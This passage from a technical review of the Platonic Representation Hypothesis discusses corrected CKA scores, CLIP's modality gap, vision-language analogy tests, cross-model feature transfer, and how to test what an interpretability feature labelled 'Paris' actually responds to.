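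Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, raise a different problem. Scores such as CKA tend to rise with the length of the embeddings even when two models are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best score over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, recompute the best score many times, and find the value $\tau$ that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

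$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.33 if $\tau$ is 0.10, but only 0.08 if $\tau$ is 0.35.

Before the correction, linear CKA between vision and language models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are near each other but not on a common overall geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. (The CKA formula that Vennam and colleagues used has no such correction.)

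Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so even this "local" agreement is coarse. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats the competing positions as different criteria for agreement, and two models can meet one and fail another. Requiring distances to match is stricter than requiring the same neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement approaches zero as the required match in distances becomes closer, both among near neighbours and across the whole arrangement.

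The quality of the captions matters too. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on Wikipedia captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer trend with DOCCI, a collection of detailed captions written by people. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with DINOv3 and scores on the exam benchmark MMLU was 0.66 with DOCCI captions and 0.46 with Wikipedia captions. Cutting the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so length isn't the main reason for the difference.

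Herbst and colleagues also compared separately trained models with CLIP. On DOCCI and COCO, the DINO encoders shared more neighbours with large text encoders than CLIP's two encoders shared with each other. The separate models scored above 0.3, while two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, score about 0.5. CLIP's lower score is less surprising given that its loss never compares two pictures directly, so training its encoders to match doesn't guarantee that they have the same neighbours. The text encoders paired with DINO are also much larger than CLIP's. The test again used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so it mostly measures coarse agreement.

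*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data describe the same world and they learn to match pairs that relate the same states of it. Next-word prediction doesn't set up such pairs, which may be why language models align with vision only partly. The paper reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligns with vision better than language models 660 times its size do.

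### The gap between CLIP's encoders

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's picture and caption embeddings occupy separate regions of the embedding space, although its training might be expected to mix them. They named this the modality gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that models of this type still often have one. Lin and colleagues measured similarities that correspond to an angle of about 70 degrees even between the embeddings of a picture and its own caption.

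A simple model shows how CLIP can work despite the gap. Let $u$ and $v$ be vectors of length 1 for the content of a picture and a caption, and let $e$ be a direction at right angles to all content. Suppose the encoders produce

$$x = \sqrt{1-g^2}\,u + g\,e, \qquad y = \sqrt{1-g^2}\,v - g\,e$$

so that every picture is displaced one way along $e$ and every caption the other way. The similarities are then

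$$x\cdot y = (1-g^2)\,u\cdot v - g^2, \qquad x\cdot x' = (1-g^2)\,u\cdot u' + g^2$$

If $g$ is 0.6, a picture is closer to an unrelated picture (similarity 0.36) than to a caption whose content matches it perfectly (0.28). The contrastive loss doesn't correct this, because the $-g^2$ term is the same for every caption and cancels out. A lower temperature can make up for the factor $1-g^2$.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it partly to how the encoders start out, since an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone and the two encoders begin with different cones. Training then keeps the cones apart, at a distance that depends on the temperature. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case without the proposed causes and still found a gap, so it attributes the gap to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality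 Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other explanations, including too little training and captions that contain less information than the pictures. Narrowing the gap after training can make CLIP perform worse, so the gap isn't simply a defect.

The gap between picture and caption vectors shows that CLIP doesn't give a picture and its caption nearly the same vector. It isn't evidence against pictures and captions being arranged in similar ways, because shifting all the picture vectors by the same amount doesn't change which pictures are close to each other. We would also expect an image of a written caption to fall on the picture side of the gap, even though its content is language, because it passes through the image encoder.

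Training with pictures also changes the text encoder. *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) compared CLIP's text encoder with GPT-2, a language model with a similar architecture. The average similarity between the vectors of different words is above 0.95 in GPT-2's top layer, but below 0.25 in every layer of CLIP. CLIP's similarities between sentences correlated at 0.73 with human ratings, while no layer of GPT-2 exceeded 0.45.

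The contrastive loss may explain more of this improvement than the pictures do. It trains CLIP to summarise a whole caption in one vector that differs from the vectors of other captions, whereas GPT-2 learns only to predict the next word. The two models also trained on different text. A text encoder trained to match pairs of sentences, without pictures, would be a better comparison. Such encoders can do better than CLIP on sentence similarity, so pictures aren't necessary for the improvement.

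### Analogies that photographs lack

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the difference between vision and language comes from the data and won't disappear with larger models. In their example from COCO, the captions of two photographs of small birds on branches have a similarity of 0.97, while the photographs themselves have a similarity of −0.06.

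Their main evidence comes from 15,455 analogies, such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK, covering 746 concepts. For the vision models, they represented each concept by the average embedding of about 5 to 10 photographs. A model completes an analogy if the right concept is among the ten nearest to the vector predicted from the other three. Every text model succeeded more than 75% of the time, and every vision model less than 45%. The right answer's average rank was worse than 100 in every vision model, compared with 373.5 for guessing.

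CLIP falls between the two groups. Its text encoders did worst among the text models, and its image encoders did best among the vision models. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that training makes each encoder more like the other, which fits the changes Wolfe and Caliskan found in the text encoder.

The test favours language because the analogies come from a collection made for word embeddings and include many countries and cities. Ten photographs can't show what France is in the way they can show what a horse looks like. DINOv3 places images of the written words "germany" and "berlin" near each other, so an image encoder can learn a relation between two names without necessarily learning the same relation between photographs of the places.

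Gideoni and colleagues conclude from these results that vision and language are linearly unalignable, meaning that no linear map can turn one set of concept vectors into the other. If a linear map $T$ took language vectors to vision vectors, then any analogy $v_A - v_B = v_C - v_D$ in language would also hold in vision, as $Tv_A - Tv_B = Tv_C - Tv_D$.

The conclusion is too strong. The argument requires exact analogies, and real ones are approximate. With only 746 concepts and vectors of 768 numbers or more, an exact linear map will nearly always exist, because no concept vector is likely to be an exact linear combination of the others. But such a map could be only a lookup table. The argument also rules out only maps from language to vision, while the connector in a multimodal language model maps vision to language.

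It matters more whether a map learned from some concepts works for others. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by connecting image classifiers to language models using captioned pictures from which they had removed a few familiar concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas. The table shows how often the finished models recognised these concepts, in percent.

| Model | Concepts removed | All pairs included |
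|---|---|---|
| Small retrieval model | 3.8 | 81.0 |
| Small captioning model | 1.2 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with an image classifier | 21.5 | 87.3 |

Both halves of each model had already learned the concepts, so this is good evidence that their representations aren't automatically compatible. But a caption counts as correct only if it names the concept. One LLaVA model described a pizza as a large round pie with a crust, which counts as a failure even though a good deal of information about the pizza clearly reached the language model.

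### Moving a feature from one model to another

A test of shared features has to go beyond similar arrangements and change something inside a network. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, begin by finding, for each word or category $t$, the direction in a layer that most increases the network's tendency to produce it:

$$v_t = J^{T}u_t$$

Here $u_t$ contains the output weights for $t$, and $J$ is the average effect of a small change in that layer on the network's final state. They then fit a rotation that maps these directions from a language model onto those of an image classifier, using nearly 600 category names, and test it on 120 others. If the rotated direction for "elephant" makes the classifier more likely to output "elephant", the two networks use partly corresponding directions.

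The classifiers never trained on text, yet adding a language model's rotated direction multiplied the relative odds of the right category by about 20. In log odds, this is 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. The reverse transfer, from classifier to language model, reached 20%. Shuffling the category names nearly eliminated the effect.

About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. The intended category rose more than all of its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. Much of what transfers therefore seems to be the broad kind of thing rather than the particular thing. Although the classifiers were never shown a word, people used words to choose their 1,000 categories, so the classifiers inherit some of the way language divides up the world.

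The directions in CLIP's and SigLIP 2's image encoders matched those of language models, but the match disappeared once Murphy and Brostow removed the part that the text encoder could explain. The DINO encoders, given linear probes as outputs, matched worse than networks with random layers. This method therefore provides no evidence that CLIP's image encoder independently learns a language model's features. It also didn't test reading, so it doesn't show whether CLIP represents the written word "elephant" and a photographed elephant with the same features.

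### What does a feature labelled "Paris" respond to?

Suppose a researcher looks at the pictures that activate a feature most and finds postcards of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" printed across the sky. The obvious label is "Paris", but the feature may respond to the tower, the letters or both. If it responds to the letters, it will also activate on a photograph of a café in Ohio called Paris, which could mislead anyone using the feature to check whether a model represents where a photograph was taken.

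Labelling the feature automatically with CLIP's text encoder has the same problem. Training brings both the tower and the lettering closer to captions that mention Paris, so we can't tell from the best-matching caption which of them activated the feature. This also applies to the text labels that Gandelsman and colleagues gave to attention heads.

Philosophers call a general version of this the disjunction problem, which is the problem of explaining why a mental state that occurs in response to two different things represents one of them rather than "either one". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the problem against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and suggests that a stronger version may require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

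For the "Paris" feature, well-chosen pictures can separate the main possibilities. The table shows what we would expect from four kinds of feature.

| Test picture | Tower detector | Letter detector | Tower or letters | Paris as a topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, no writing | High | Low | High | High |
| "Paris" on a plain background | Low | High | High | High |
| "Parts" or "Paxis" on a plain background | Low | Fairly high | Fairly high | Low |
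| "Louvre" on a plain background | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Louvre, no writing | Low | Low | Low | High |

It is better to make the text-free pictures by covering the word in the original pictures, as Westerhoff and colleagues did with their sticky notes. Different photographs without writing may also differ in other ways, such as being holiday snaps instead of postcards, and the feature could respond to that difference. Erasing a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture checks whether the editing itself changes the response.

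If the feature responds to both the real word "Parts" and the nonsense word "Paxis", it probably detects letters or pieces of words. If it responds to neither, it may recognise the whole word "Paris", with or without its meaning. The picture of the word "Louvre" tests for meaning, because a response to it can't come from the spelling of "Paris". It could still come from training on museum posters that print the two words together.

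Running the same pictures through an untrained network shows how much of a pattern comes from overlapping pixels, as it did for look-alike words in Gjølbye and colleagues' test. Comparing CLIP with an image-only model trained on the same pictures would help show whether the feature depends on captions.

Switching the feature off can then show what the model uses it for. If the model uses it to recognise the Eiffel Tower, it should become worse at recognising the tower in a photograph without text. If the model uses it to respond to the word "Paris", writing "Paris" on a photograph of London should have less effect. Even if both happen, the feature may still combine two separate detectors. To check this, one could switch off the heads that carry text and leave the feature on. If the feature stopped responding to the word but still responded to the tower, the word and the tower would be reaching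 it by different routes.
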